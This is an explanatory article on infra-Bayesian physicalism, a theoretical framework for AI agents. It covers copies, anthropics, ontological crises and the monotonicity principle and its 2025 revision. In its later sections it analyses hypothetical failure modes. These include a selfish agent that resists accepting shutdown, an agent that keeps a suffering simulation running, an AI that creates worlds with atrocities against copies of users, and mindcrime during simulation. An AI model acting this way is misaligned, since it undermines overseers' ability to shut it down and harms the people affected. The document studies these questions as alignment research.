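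Hypotheses in which everything happens also tend to lose influence. Suppose an agent can go through the left or right door, and its loss is 0 if it sees a green room anywhere in the universe and 1 otherwise. Under one hypothesis, with a probability of 0.1, only the left door leads to a green room. Under another, with a probability of 0.9, the universe is vast enough to contain every possible experience. The universe then runs the agent's code on "green room" whichever door the agent plans to take, so the loss is 0. The expected loss is therefore 0 for the left door and 0.1 for the right, and the agent chooses the left door because of the less probable hypothesis.

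This could help with Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form by chance, with false memories, in a large or long-lived enough universe. If a few such brains appear with memories of steps that never ran, the fair definition excludes them. If so many appear that every step of every history runs somewhere, the hypothesis describing that universe stops influencing the agent's decisions. But the real universe might contain every experience, and the agent would then base its decisions entirely on false hypotheses. It could not do better by its own standard, since no policy would change its loss.

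Kosoy and Appel note that the cancellation can fail if the loss depends on the agent's actions and not on its observations. An agent that dislikes going left would still care about its policy in a universe where everything happens. They consider such loss functions contrived.

### Why identical copies do not count

Filan asked how the theory compares a universe with one copy of the agent to a universe with ten. Kosoy answered that the number of copies makes no difference and is not even well defined. α records which outputs leave a trace in the physical world. Once one machine has recorded that the code chose "left" on a certain history, nine more machines running the same code on the same history add nothing to α.

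Kosoy's argument for this treatment starts with two servers in separate rooms, each running the same AI. Most people would count two copies. If we move the servers into the same room, there are presumably still two. Now suppose there is only one computer, which calculates every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays. It is unclear whether this machine runs one copy or two, or whether a computer with thicker wires, which carry more electrons for the same calculation, runs more copies than an ordinary one. Kosoy sees no general way to decide what counts as a separate copy.

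A critic could reply that some cases are clear even when the boundary is vague. We cannot say exactly how many grains of sand make a heap, but some piles are certainly heaps, and two servers in different cities may just as clearly be two copies. The physicalist treatment also has a sharp boundary. A million robots with identical histories count as one, but if one robot's camera records a single pixel differently, they count as two.

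Philosophers usually discuss such cases using two rival rules. Under the self-sampling assumption, which comes from Nick Bostrom's work on observation selection effects, you reason as if you were a random member of some reference class of observers. *Anthropics without Reference Classes* objects that the choice of class is arbitrary and that the classes correspond to nothing physical. Under the self-indication assumption, you give each hypothesis extra weight in proportion to the number of observers who could be you.

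Suppose someone flips a fair coin to decide how many copies of an agent to create, and the agent must then bet on how the coin landed. The table gives the weight on tails under each approach. For the self-sampling assumption, the reference class is the set of copies. In the second case, the agent cares only about the bet it makes in a red room.

| Case | Self-sampling | Self-indication | Physicalist agent |
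|---|---|---|---|
| Heads: one copy. Tails: ten identical copies. | 1/2 | 10/11 | 1/2 |
| Heads: one copy, in a red room. Tails: one copy in a red room and nine in green rooms. The agent sees red. | 1/11 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first case, the self-indication assumption favours tails because there are more copies. In the second, the self-sampling assumption favours heads because a randomly chosen copy would always see red after heads but only one time in ten after tails. The physicalist agent considers only whether its code runs on "red room", which happens in both worlds. It needs no reference class and does not count copies.

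The best-known objection to the self-indication assumption is Bostrom's case of the presumptuous philosopher, who, without doing any experiments, is nearly certain of one cosmological theory because it implies a trillion times as many observers as its rival. The physicalist agent favours larger universes only up to a point. Suppose each planet independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of running the agent's code on its present history. The probability that the code runs somewhere is then 0.001 with one planet, about 0.63 with a thousand, and almost exactly 1 with a million. A universe with a trillion planets therefore has almost no further advantage over one with a million, while the self-indication assumption would favour it by a factor of a million.

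The drawback is that the theory gives no probability for what an agent will see after someone copies it. If nine copies are about to wake in green rooms and one in a red room, many people would give green a probability of 0.9. The physicalist agent knows only that its code will run on both inputs. Kosoy and Appel suggest that an agent that thinks of itself in Cartesian terms might need to add a "theory of epiphenomena" to its physics to predict which copy's experiences it will have.

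A separate model of Kosoy's suggests that such probabilities would be hard to define in any case. A large population of robots toss coins, and then all press the same one of two buttons. The first button duplicates every robot that saw heads, and the second duplicates every robot that saw tails. Afterwards, two thirds of the robots remember heads if they pressed the first button, and one third if they pressed the second. To a typical robot, the chance of heads therefore seems to depend on a choice it made after the toss. Kosoy argues that infra-Bayesian agents can learn such environments, while Bayesian agents probably cannot. Kosoy also argues that different ways of counting robots are like different frames of reference, none more correct than the others.

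### Why there is no perfect physicalist agent

The decision rule treats the code G and the policy π as if they could vary independently. In reality, the code determines the policy, and the designer of an agent chooses only the code. Kosoy and Appel therefore define a score for code, which they call physicalist intelligence, g. Let G* be the policy that the code G actually follows, and let ξ be a probability distribution over policies that serves as a baseline. Then

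g(G) = −log Pr[Lpol(π) ≤ Lpol(G*)],

where π is a random policy drawn from ξ. Both losses are calculated for an agent whose code is G. With logarithms to base 2, g is 10 if one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the agent. In the example with hypotheses A and B, suppose the baseline gives a probability of 1/2 to each action. Code that goes right has a g of 1, because half of the random policies do as well. Code that goes left has a g of 0, because all of them do.

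A physicalist equivalent of AIXI would have infinite g. But an agent always does as well as itself, so if the baseline gives its policy any probability p above 0, g is at most −log p. With a simplicity prior as the baseline, g cannot be much larger than the number of bits needed to specify the policy. AIXI is also uncomputable, so it has no source code that a physicalist agent could look for in the universe.

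Kosoy and Appel consider extending the definition to agents that no single program computes. The ideal agent would then be a G whose policy is the best one for an agent with code G. This creates a fixed-point problem, because changing the policy changes the code, which may change which policy is best.

A toy case shows how the search for a fixed point can fail. Suppose there are only two possible codes, one that goes left and one that goes right, and a judge reads the agent's code. The judge gives the left-going code a loss of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, and gives the right-going code the reverse. Each code would do better with the other's policy, so neither follows the policy that is best for it. Kosoy and Appel claim only that the general problem has no obvious solution, not that it has none.

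Kosoy and Appel expect that extending the theory to an unlimited time horizon would allow agents with arbitrarily high finite g, though they list proving that g is unbounded as an open problem. Such an agent would use quining to obtain its own code, search through policies by brute force until it found one whose loss was within a small margin ε of the best possible, and then follow it. This avoids the circle because the designer fixes the whole program, including the search routine, before the search begins, so the program can treat its own text as data and calculate what each policy would achieve.

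Many programs fit this description, and each searches for itself rather than the others, so the theory does not single out one correct agent. Kosoy thinks this might help with puzzles in which a particular updateless agent does worse than a conventional one, since an agent that follows the same theory but has different code might do as well as the conventional agent.

Humans do not know their own source code, but Kosoy does not see this as an obstacle. A person who wants to follow the theory can carry out a written procedure that uses quining to refer to its own text, and so run a physicalist agent in their head. To calculate g for an existing agent, only the person doing the calculation needs to know the agent's code.

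## What a physicalist agent can value

A physicalist agent's loss, L(y, α), depends only on what programs output and on which of those outputs are manifest. It does not refer to physical things such as paperclips, diamonds or happy people. Kosoy and Appel chose this form because a goal that refers to such things can lose its meaning when the agent's theory of physics changes.

### Goals that no longer refer to anything

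Suppose designers build an agent to make paperclips, and it models the world as a list of objects, some labeled "paperclip". The agent then learns that the world consists of quantum fields. Its new model predicts more accurately but contains nothing labeled "paperclip", so the agent cannot tell which futures are better. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this situation an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that a model treats as existing.

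To resolve it, de Blanc translates each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, and gives it the expected utility of that distribution. An algorithm searches for translations in both directions that let each model predict the other's behaviour as accurately as possible. In the test case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five positions. The best translation from ten runs matches the two ends with the old ends, the second position with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It matches the middle position with the old second or third, each with a probability of about a half. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end.

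If the agent had wanted to stand at the old second position, the same translation would give a utility of 1 to the new second position and about 0.5 to the middle one. The algorithm would make the middle position about half as good, although nobody chose this value. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for finite-state models and takes too much computation for large ones.

Keeping the old ontology is no better. The article *ontology identification* describes a version of AIXI that wants diamonds and considers only universes made of classical atoms. If it saw the results of quantum physics experiments, its simplest explanation would be an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe that contains the computer, and ignore ours.

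The agent could ask its programmers what to do, but it might be just as unsure how to find programmers among quantum fields. Any answer also involves a choice about values. For example, carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. An agent that has just learned about neutrons must decide whether a diamond made of carbon-14 still counts as a diamond.

### Why the loss refers to programs

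Designers could state the goal in one fixed vocabulary and require every physicalist hypothesis to include a map from its own physical states to that vocabulary. A hypothesis about quantum fields would then specify which field states contain paperclips. Kosoy and Appel reject this because the map is a bridge rule. It makes each hypothesis longer, and it makes exceptions that mention paperclips short to describe. In their example, the fine-structure constant doubles if all the paperclips are red. The example with the towel over the camera has the same fault.

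The map would also help anyone trying to deceive the agent. A simulator in another universe could use the goal's vocabulary to write a description of our world directly into the particles of its own universe. The map for that universe would be very short, so the agent would give more weight to the hypothesis that it lives there.

The physicalist loss avoids such maps. Each hypothesis has its own physical states, but all hypotheses refer to the same programs, so the loss function keeps its meaning when the physics changes. Two agents with different bodies and senses can also have the same loss function, which is useful for giving an AI a person's values.

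Kosoy gave Filan several examples of such values. A selfish agent wants the universe to run the agent's own code with an input that describes a nice bath and tasty food. A more generous agent cares about programs that represent other people, or about one large program that represents a whole society. A paperclip maximizer needs a model of physics in which someone can define a paperclip, and it wants the universe to run that model in a state with many paperclips.

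A translation is still necessary, because a hypothesis about quantum fields must imply that the universe runs the paperclip program. The bridge transform provides this translation for every hypothesis, so each one doesn't need its own.

### The selfish agent

Kosoy and Appel use one method to turn ordinary loss functions into physicalist ones. They start with a loss for every complete history and work out which partial histories the universe runs. They assign each of these partial histories the highest loss of any complete history that extends it, and the loss of (y, α) is the lowest of these values. The resulting loss function satisfies the monotonicity principle, under which running more programs can never increase the loss.

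For a selfish agent, let ℓ(d) be the loss of a destiny d. An experienced history, ha, is a real history h followed by the action a that the code chooses on h according to every member of α. Then

L(y, α) = min over experienced histories ha of [max over destinies d that begin with ha of ℓ(d)].

Suppose an agent either enters a house or walks away. If it enters, it sees a red or a green room, and then sits or stands.

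| Destiny | Loss ℓ |
|---|---|
| Enter, red, sit | 2 |
| Enter, red, stand | 6 |
| Enter, green, sit | 1 |
| Enter, green, stand | 9 |
| Any destiny that begins with walking away | 10 |

The history "enter" on its own leaves the first four destinies open, so its worst-case loss is 9. The next table gives the agent's loss in four universes where the code runs at the first step and enters the house.

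| What the universe runs next | Worst-case losses of the experienced histories | L(y, α) |
|---|---|---|
| A copy sits in a red room | 9, 2 | 2 |
| Nothing | 9 | 9 |
| One copy sits in a red room, another stands in a green room | 9, 2, 9 | 2 |
| One copy stands in a red room, another sits in a green room | 9, 6, 1 | 1 |

If there is one copy and it lives to the time horizon, the loss is the one assigned to its life. If its life ends early, after it enters, the loss is that of the worst life it could have gone on to have. With several copies, only the best-off copy counts, so the copy that stands in the green room in the third universe does not affect the loss.

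A copy that starts with a false memory of entering the house does not count either, because its history is not real. If the universe runs nothing else, there are no experienced histories and the formula has nothing to minimise. The natural convention is then to use the worst loss of any destiny, which is 10 here.

Kosoy and Appel admit that this definition is somewhat arbitrary. Kosoy has said that a sum over programs would also be possible, but that the minimum seems less extreme. Kosoy and Appel do prove that if a physicalist hypothesis describes an ordinary environment, separate from the agent, each policy has the same loss under this definition as it would for a Cartesian agent.

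The agreement can fail if something in the environment simulates the agent. Suppose the agent's own life has a loss of 9, but a predictor has run the agent's code from the first step and simulated a life with a loss of 1. The simulation is then the best-off copy, so the agent's loss is 1. Kosoy and Appel consider this an artifact. They suggest that a non-selfish loss function could count only the copies in "baseline reality", but they have not constructed one.

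### States that the agent does not see

Suppose an agent sends medicine to a patient it will never meet, and cares about the patient's health rather than the reports it receives. Its loss must then depend on a hidden state, the patient's condition. This also requires a program T and a rule E. T takes the present state, the agent's action and a choice by nature, and returns the next state. E specifies what the agent observes in each state.

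A history that includes hidden states is admissible if it meets three conditions.

1. Its actions and observations form an experienced history.
2. Each observation is the one that E gives for the state at that time.
3. Each new state is the output of T, according to every member of α.

The loss is again that of the best admissible history, assuming its worst continuation. The patient's recovery therefore counts only if the universe runs the computation that leads to it. A forged report of a recovery does not lower the agent's loss, because the report does not match any state that T has produced. The admissible history ends there, and the agent must assume the worst about what follows.

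In another version, T does not take the agent's action as an input. The agent can then affect the hidden states only if its hypotheses link the output of its own code to the outputs of T.

### Gliders

Some goals do not involve the agent. For example, an agent might want the universe to contain gliders, which are small patterns that move across the grid in Conway's Game of Life. The Game of Life is a cellular automaton in which each cell is alive or dead, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours.

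For each number of steps t, let Tₜ be the program that takes the states of all cells that can affect a given cell within t steps and returns that cell's state t steps later. A region of history is a finite set of cells at particular times, with a state for each. It counts as real if it meets two conditions.

1. For every cell in the region, it also contains all the earlier cells that could have affected that cell.
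2. Every member of α agrees that the programs Tₜ produce the later states in the region from the earlier ones.

For example, the state of one cell after two steps depends on 9 cells after one step and 25 cells at the start, so the smallest region that contains it has 35 cells. For this region to be real, the universe must run T₁ for each of the 9 cells after one step, and both T₁ and T₂ for the cell after two steps. The states at the start need no computation, so the loss should ignore gliders that are already there. The agent's loss is the lowest loss of any real region, assuming the worst about the rest of the grid.

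This definition causes a problem for an agent that wants as many gliders as possible. The programs take a pattern of cells as input, but not its position on the grid. If the universe has run the history of one glider, a region containing a million widely separated copies of that history also meets both conditions. A single simulated glider would therefore satisfy the agent as fully as a million.

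For the definition to be useful, the agent's hypotheses must also leave the results of long computations open. A cell and its neighbours have only 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns, so a universe could easily run T₁ on all of them. The outputs of T₂, T₃ and so on follow from the outputs of T₁, so under a hypothesis that contained all these logical connections, those programs would count as running too. Every possible history would then be real, and the agent could not improve anything.

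### Diamonds

A theory of physics resembles a cellular automaton with more complicated rules, so Kosoy and Appel propose the same method for an agent that wants diamonds. Someone must first choose the theory in which to define "diamond". It could be classical physics, with diamonds defined by their chemical properties, or non-relativistic quantum mechanics, with diamonds defined by their molecular structure. The two definitions may pick out the same objects in our universe but different ones in other universes. Kosoy and Appel regard the choice between them as a matter of definition, with no right answer. If the theory is incomplete, Knightian uncertainty covers whatever it leaves out.

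A history with diamonds is real if the universe runs the computation that simulates it. A physicalist agent can therefore accept quantum physics and keep a classical definition of diamond, unlike the AIXI that believes only in classical atoms. But this requires the quantum world to run the classical programs, and classical physics is only approximately true. Suppose a program gives an atom's position to ten decimal places, and real crystals match only the first four. Nothing physical then depends on the other six digits, so the program is at most partly running. Rounding the output would help, but someone would have to decide how much to round.

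Kosoy and Appel do not know what to do if the chosen theory is stochastic, meaning its laws give only probabilities. If a program took the result of each chance event as an input, the universe might run both a likely history and a very unlikely one, and the definition would not give the likely one more weight.

They think human values are not very different from wanting diamonds. Most of what we value involves people and their relationships, and our brains contain an implicit "theory of people" that could serve as the chosen physics. Such a theory would have its own borderline cases, as carbon-14 is for diamonds. *Ontology identification* gives the example of chimpanzees, which have some but not all of a person's mental abilities. Any exact theory of people would settle how much chimpanzees count.

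### Is a simulated diamond enough?

A physicalist agent that wants diamonds would be just as satisfied with a computer that simulates a universe full of them, and building the computer would probably take fewer resources than making the diamonds. To someone who wanted real diamonds, this would look like the same failure as an agent putting a photograph of smiling faces in front of its camera instead of making people smile.

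In the photograph case the agent is mistaken about the world, whereas the agent with the computer knows exactly what it has made. But as with Filan's chairs and sofas, L(y, α) cannot express a preference for the real thing. This is harder to accept for diamonds than for people, because a simulated person might have a mind, while a simulated diamond can't be worn.

### Harmful simulations

An AI that predicts people by simulating them in detail might create minds that suffer inside its own computations, a problem AI safety researchers call mindcrime. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* claims that physicalist agents handle this problem by default. To such an agent, a suffering person's program matters equally whether it runs in a brain, a distant supercomputer or the agent's own processor. So if the agent wants to know how someone would react to bad news, it has a reason to narrow down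 the answer with rules of thumb instead of running a full simulation.

The agent has a reason to avoid simulating a suffering person only if its loss function counts the suffering as bad. The 2021 version does not allow that, because running one more program can never increase the loss, so the 2025 revision is needed. Even then, the agent weighs the suffering against its other losses. If it counts a simulated person's pain as a loss of 4, it will still run the simulation when the result lowers its other losses by 5. It may also be unable to tell whether a program contains a suffering person without running much of it.

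*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* adds the caveat that fear of mindcrime may interfere with learning. An agent learns about programs by running them, and it cannot experiment freely if any experiment might do serious harm. The paper suggests that the agent could ignore mindcrime on a single trusted computer. Kosoy's later proposal for how physicalist agents learn similarly ignores any harm that the agent's computational experiments do directly during training. The loss function would therefore not protect simulated people while the agent is experimenting most freely.

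## The monotonicity principle and the 2025 attempt to remove it

In the 2021 theory, the monotonicity principle says that running more programs can never increase an agent's loss, so the agent cannot treat the running of any program as bad. Kosoy told Filan that this was the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework. Kosoy and Appel derived the principle from the bridge transform and the rule of planning for the worst case, rather than adopting it as an ethical assumption.

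### Why the agent cannot want a program not to run

Since a smaller α means that more is running, the principle says that a smaller α never has a larger loss:

if y ∈ α ⊆ α′, then L(y, α) ≤ L(y, α′).

The derivation starts from the fact that the 2021 transform sets only a lower limit on which programs are running. Suppose we take any contribution that the transform allows and replace the α in some of its triples with a smaller set that still contains y. The new contribution meets the first condition of the definition because y is still in α. It also meets the second, because replacing y with s(y) deletes the weight of every triple whose α does not contain s(y), and a smaller α can only cause more deletions. What remains is no larger than before, and an ultracontribution contains everything smaller than its members. So whatever the agent believes, it must allow for more programs to be running.

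An agent that plans for the worst case then acts on the worst of these possibilities. Let Lmax be the loss function

Lmax(y, α) = max of L(y, α′) over all α′ ⊆ α that contain y.

Kosoy and Appel prove that L and Lmax have the same worst-case expected loss under any belief that the 2021 transform produces. Lmax always obeys the monotonicity principle, so if designers write a loss function L that violates the principle, the agent will behave exactly as if they had written Lmax.

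In one example, a machine is running the program of a suffering person, which outputs 0 or 1. The designers give the agent a loss of 10 if the program runs anywhere and 0 if it does not. Switching the machine off adds 1 to the agent's loss. Once the machine is off, the physical world is the same whatever the program would output, so α can be {0, 1}, which means the program is not running. But α can also be {0} or {1}.

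| Action | Loss the designers intended | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the machine on | 10 | 10 |
| Switch it off | 1 | 11 |

The agent leaves the machine on. If the program were instead a happy person, with a loss of 10 when it did not run, leaving the machine on would have a loss of 0 and switching it off a loss of 11, so the agent would do what the designers wanted. The agent can work to make a program run, but never to prevent one from running.

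Averaging over hypotheses does not help here, because under every hypothesis in the prior, the transform leaves open that any given program is running. In the example of crossing the street, averaging kept the agent from being paralysed by the worst case because most of the hypotheses limited the chance of an accident.

The transform leaves this open because a closer look at the world might always reveal more programs. Kosoy's example is that unknown structures below the level of quantum fields may encode large numbers of suffering humans.

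A Bayesian might grant this possibility but give it a very low probability. Even someone sure of the hidden suffering would usually want to prevent further, visible suffering. The physicalist agent lacks this motive because it does not count copies. If the program may already be running somewhere below the quantum fields, running it again on a desktop computer makes no difference to the agent.

### Red rooms, green rooms and death

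To explain the principle to a reader, Kosoy used a selfish agent that has no memory and can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. If we ignore entangled facts, there are four cases: the universe runs the agent's code on neither input, on red alone, on green alone, or on both. The principle requires that

L(neither) ≥ L(red) ≥ L(both) and L(neither) ≥ L(green) ≥ L(both).

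No inequality connects L(red) with L(green), so the agent may prefer either colour by any margin. But it cannot prefer seeing nothing to seeing a colour. Suppose its designers want it to like red rooms and to hate green ones so much that it would rather see nothing. The table shows the losses they might choose and, in the last column, the corresponding values of Lmax. Each value of Lmax is the largest intended loss among that case and the cases in which more is running.

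| What the agent sees | Intended loss | Loss on which it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 10 |
| Red only | 0 | 6 |
| Green only | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

The agent still tries to see a red room. But it does not try to keep copies of itself out of green rooms, and it no longer prefers seeing nothing to seeing a green room.

Under the monotonicity principle, no outcome is worse than death for a selfish agent, and more copies of itself can never be bad. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to accept being shut down. For an agent that cares about more than itself, no outcome is worse than the destruction of everything it cares about. Adding a world that has no causal contact with ours can never make things worse, whatever happens in it.

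Two physicalist agents also cannot have exactly opposed interests in which programs the universe runs. If one agent's loss is L and the other's is −L, and both obey the principle, then running more programs can neither raise nor lower L, so L would not depend on α.

These comparisons hold the correct computational universe y fixed. An agent's loss may also depend on what a program would output, whether or not it runs, but Kosoy thinks this does not change the overall picture. People, however, can easily imagine that some lives are worse than no life and that it would be better if some worlds did not exist. Kosoy and Appel accept that such preferences seem coherent.

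### Four responses from 2021

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the paper in which Kosoy and Appel introduced the theory, lists four ways to respond to the principle, roughly from most to least plausible. The first is that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but humans are not perfect physicalists. Our ancestors did not need to be physicalists to survive, and it took people many centuries to stop thinking of human minds as metaphysically special. This may explain why the principle feels wrong to us, but it does not help anyone who wants to give an AI human values, because those values would still have to take a form that the AI can use. Kosoy and Appel suggest that we may need a theory of Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe.

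Kosoy later sketched such a theory, in which each hypothesis also specifies how physical states correspond to the actions and observations of one privileged agent, such as the human user of an AI. The AI's loss could then depend on the user's history without any monotonicity constraint. However, this correspondence is a bridge rule for the user, which again makes hypotheses longer. The AI might come to believe it is in a simulation that an ordinary physicalist agent would consider unlikely. Kosoy does not count this as a failure of alignment, because the user would find the same simulation hypothesis convincing.

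Kosoy and Appel also consider that the formalism may be wrong. They mention an easy way to escape the principle, which is to keep only the beliefs in the transform under which as little as possible is running. They rejected this in 2021 because it would break the rule that more information never adds possibilities, which they expected to damage the agent's ability to learn. The 2025 revision uses a version of this method.

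A more surprising proposal is that agents who seem to prefer death are uncertain whether death is the end. An agent deciding whether to die has never died before, so if its prior is open-minded, it gives some probability to hypotheses in which its code continues to run afterwards. Suppose the worst possible loss is 10 and the agent expects a loss of 9 if it lives. If it is certain that death ends everything, it assigns death a loss of 10 and prefers to live. If it gives a probability of 0.2 to an afterlife with a loss of 0, death has an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and the agent prefers to die.

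The proposed account reproduces the choice but not the reason for it. Someone can believe that death is final and still prefer it to years of agony. Under the account, anyone who stops believing in an afterlife should become willing to endure any amount of pain rather than die.

Kosoy and Appel's last option is to accept the principle and its odd consequences as correct. A reader commenting on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* offers some support for this. The reader suggests that evolution gave us crude signals for avoiding situations that would nearly end our chances of reproducing, and that these signals can produce an overriding wish to escape suffering, even by ceasing to exist. On this view, evolution with unlimited computing power would never have made creatures that prefer not to exist. The commenter admits that the idea is speculative. Even if it is true, the origin of a preference does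 not show that the preference is mistaken, since evolution also gave us our wish to live.

### How much harm the principle would do

Kosoy and Appel argue that an AI that obeyed the principle might still serve people well. In their toy model, a user cares about the history of a cellular automaton, and the AI uses the physicalist version of the user's loss, which counts only the best history the universe runs. They expect the result to be close to optimal for the user in all probable scenarios.

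Their optimism is easier to understand given how few comparisons the principle affects. It applies only when everything running in one case is also running in the other. It does not apply to two different histories of the same society, because each contains computations the other lacks. Suppose the user assigns a loss of 1 to a history in which everyone thrives and a loss of 4 to a history in which one person suffers throughout. An AI that can bring about either will choose the first. The principle prevents the AI from counting a suffering person's program, taken alone, as bad, but the AI can still prefer a society whose program does not include the suffering.

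The AI could choose badly if its only options were destroying everything and a future worse than destruction. Kosoy and Appel reply that if these are the only options, something has probably gone terribly wrong already. But the same comparison arises whenever plans carry small risks of these outcomes. Suppose two plans each have a 99% chance of an excellent future. The first has a 1% chance of destruction, and the second has a 1% chance of a future that the user considers worse than destruction. The AI will never prefer the first plan, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

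It could also go wrong by creating several disconnected worlds, some good and some terrible, since only the best one would affect its loss. Kosoy and Appel see little incentive for this in most cases, except when an AI has to find a compromise between several users. Suppose that Alice and Bob could share a world in which each has a loss of 10. The AI could instead create one world that is perfect for Alice but contains atrocities against copies of Bob, and another with the roles reversed. Each user assigns a loss of 0 to one world and, say, 100 to the other. The AI counts only the better world for each user, so it calculates a total loss of 0 for the two worlds and 20 for the shared one. It therefore creates the two separate worlds.

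Kosoy and Appel conclude that the principle might not cause extreme misalignment, but they say the question needs more careful analysis and that they may have overlooked serious failures. About a year later, in a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called the apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution Kosoy knew of then required "biting a strange philosophical bullet", but Kosoy still considered the theory the best guess about naturalized induction.

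In April 2023, a critic argued that infra-Bayesianism itself, not only its physicalist form, leads to the same principle under some extra assumptions that the critic found reasonable. If an agent's beliefs always allow for suffering that it cannot see or prevent, that suffering is always part of the worst case it plans for. The critic considered this a significant flaw in infra-Bayesianism as a theory that people could apply. But the argument depends on what the agent's beliefs leave open, which the 2025 revision changes.

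### A wider class of hypotheses

Marcus Ogren published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* in April 2025 and credited Kosoy with all of its mathematics. The paper first sets out which beliefs about computational universes and manifest facts make sense, and calls these computationalist hypotheses. It then discusses how an agent could derive them from physics.

A computationalist hypothesis Λ is an ultracontribution on pairs (y, α) that meets two conditions.

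1. Λ gives weight only to pairs in which y is a member of α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ and every contribution in Λ, if we replace y with s(y) in each pair and delete the weight of any pair whose new y lies outside its α, the result is also in Λ.

These are almost the conditions that define the 2021 transform, but now they apply to Λ itself. Suppose Γ has three members, 1, 2 and 3, and Λ allows the pair (1, {1, 2, 3}). The physical world is then compatible with all three computational universes, so Λ must also allow (2, {1, 2, 3}) and (3, {1, 2, 3}). If Λ allows (1, {1}), it need not allow any other pair, because the physical world is compatible only with 1.

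The second condition applies to probabilities as well as certainties. Suppose Λ contains a contribution in which a program is not running and its output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If s replaces every output with 0, all the weight moves to 0, so Λ must also contain the belief that the output is certainly 0. Likewise, it must contain the belief that the output is certainly 1. A computationalist hypothesis in which a program is certainly not running therefore cannot limit the probabilities of that program's outputs.

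The conditions guarantee, as described earlier, that a program must run if its output determines whether another program runs. Kosoy adds that if two programs are logically equivalent, either both run or neither does.

Every belief about manifest facts that the 2021 transform produces is a computationalist hypothesis, but those beliefs must also allow for more programs to be running. The new definition drops this requirement. For a single program whose possible outputs are 0 and 1, the hypothesis containing all contributions on the pairs (0, {0, 1}) and (1, {0, 1}), and no others, satisfies the new definition. Under this hypothesis, the program is certainly not running and its output could be either number. The 2021 transform cannot produce this belief because it would have to add the pairs (0, {0}) and (1, {1}).

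*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proves that combining computationalist hypotheses in any of several ways gives another computationalist hypothesis. An agent can average hypotheses using a prior as weights. It can accept two hypotheses at once by keeping only the contributions that both contain. It can also express Knightian uncertainty between two hypotheses by taking both sets of contributions and all their mixtures. The class that the 2021 transform produces is not closed under all of these operations. The paper treats the new results as weak evidence that the definition is natural, which seems fair, since none of them is surprising.

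### The conservative bridge transform

An agent still needs a way to get from a belief about physics to a computationalist hypothesis. Kosoy proposed assuming that a program does not run unless the physicalist hypothesis contains a reason why it must. This assumption can only be made exact with a way to compare how much is running under different contributions. The paper calls this comparison the information order.

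One triple is below another in this order if they have the same y and x, and the α of the first is a subset of the α of the second. A contribution θ₁ is below θ₂ if we can match all the weight in θ₁ with weight in θ₂ on equal or higher triples. A higher position therefore means less is running. A contribution is maximal if the transform allows no other contribution above it.

The conservative bridge transform of a physicalist hypothesis Θ works in four steps.

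1. Apply the 2021 transform to Θ.
2. Keep only the maximal contributions.
3. For every function s from Γ to Γ, replace y with s(y) in these contributions, delete the weight of any triple whose new y lies outside its α, and add the results to the set.
4. Add all mixtures and limits of the contributions in the set, and all smaller contributions.

The second step removes the monotonicity principle. The third ensures that the result meets the second condition for a computationalist hypothesis, and the fourth turns it into an ultracontribution.

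When Θ is total uncertainty about a list of pairs (y, x), the conservative transform gives each physical state the largest α that the 2021 transform allows.

The difference is easiest to see with one program, whose output is 0 or 1, and a single physical state. If the agent is totally uncertain about the output, the 2021 transform allows every contribution on four combinations of y and α: (0, {0}), (1, {1}), (0, {0, 1}) and (1, {0, 1}). Any weight on (0, {0}) can move up to (0, {0, 1}), and any on (1, {1}) to (1, {0, 1}), so the maximal contributions have all their weight on the last two combinations. Replacing one output with the other only moves weight between these two, so the third step adds nothing. Under the conservative transform, the program is therefore not running.

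Now suppose the agent is certain that the output is 0. The combination (0, {0, 1}) fails even the 2021 test, because replacing 0 with 1 gives an output that the hypothesis excludes. Only (0, {0}) remains, so both transforms imply that the program is running. The table also gives the worst-case loss for an agent whose loss is 10 if the program runs and 0 if it does not.

| Belief about the output | 2021 transform | Loss | 2025 transform | Loss |
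|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | May be running | 10 | Not running | 0 |
| Certainty that it is 0 | Running | 10 | Running | 10 |

The agent in the earlier example can now switch off the machine. When the machine is on, it displays the output of the suffering person's program, so the program is running and the loss is 10. When the machine is off, the physical state is compatible with both outputs, so α is {0, 1} and the only loss is the 1 incurred by switching it off.

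The revision also gives designers more choice about how a selfish agent values its copies. If one copy's life has a loss of 2 and another's has a loss of 9, the 2021 construction gives the agent a loss of 2, that of the best-off copy. An agent with the 2025 transform could instead use the sum (11), the average (5.5), or the loss of the worse-off copy (9). Copies with identical histories would still count as one. The mathematics no longer determines which rule to use, so the choice is a question about values, and the paper does not recommend any of these rules.

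### What the paper proves

The conservative transform always produces a computationalist hypothesis once we drop the physical states. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also proves that the transform leaves computationalist hypotheses unchanged. As in the similar test of the 2021 transform, we treat the original α as the physical state. The new set of manifest facts can be as large as the original α but no larger, so the maximal contributions are those in which the two sets are equal, and the transform returns the original hypothesis.

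The conservative transform can therefore produce every computationalist hypothesis. To obtain a given hypothesis, we use its own manifest facts as the physical states. So the transform places no limit on what an agent can believe about which programs run, beyond the two conditions in the definition. In the 2021 version, such a limit led to the monotonicity principle.

### What the revision costs

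With the 2021 transform, ruling out some of the contributions in a hypothesis never adds possibilities to the result. The table above shows that the conservative transform lacks this property. It excludes the possibility that the program is running when the belief is total uncertainty, but implies that the program is running when the belief is narrowed to certainty that the output is 0. Ogren gives this counterexample in a footnote.

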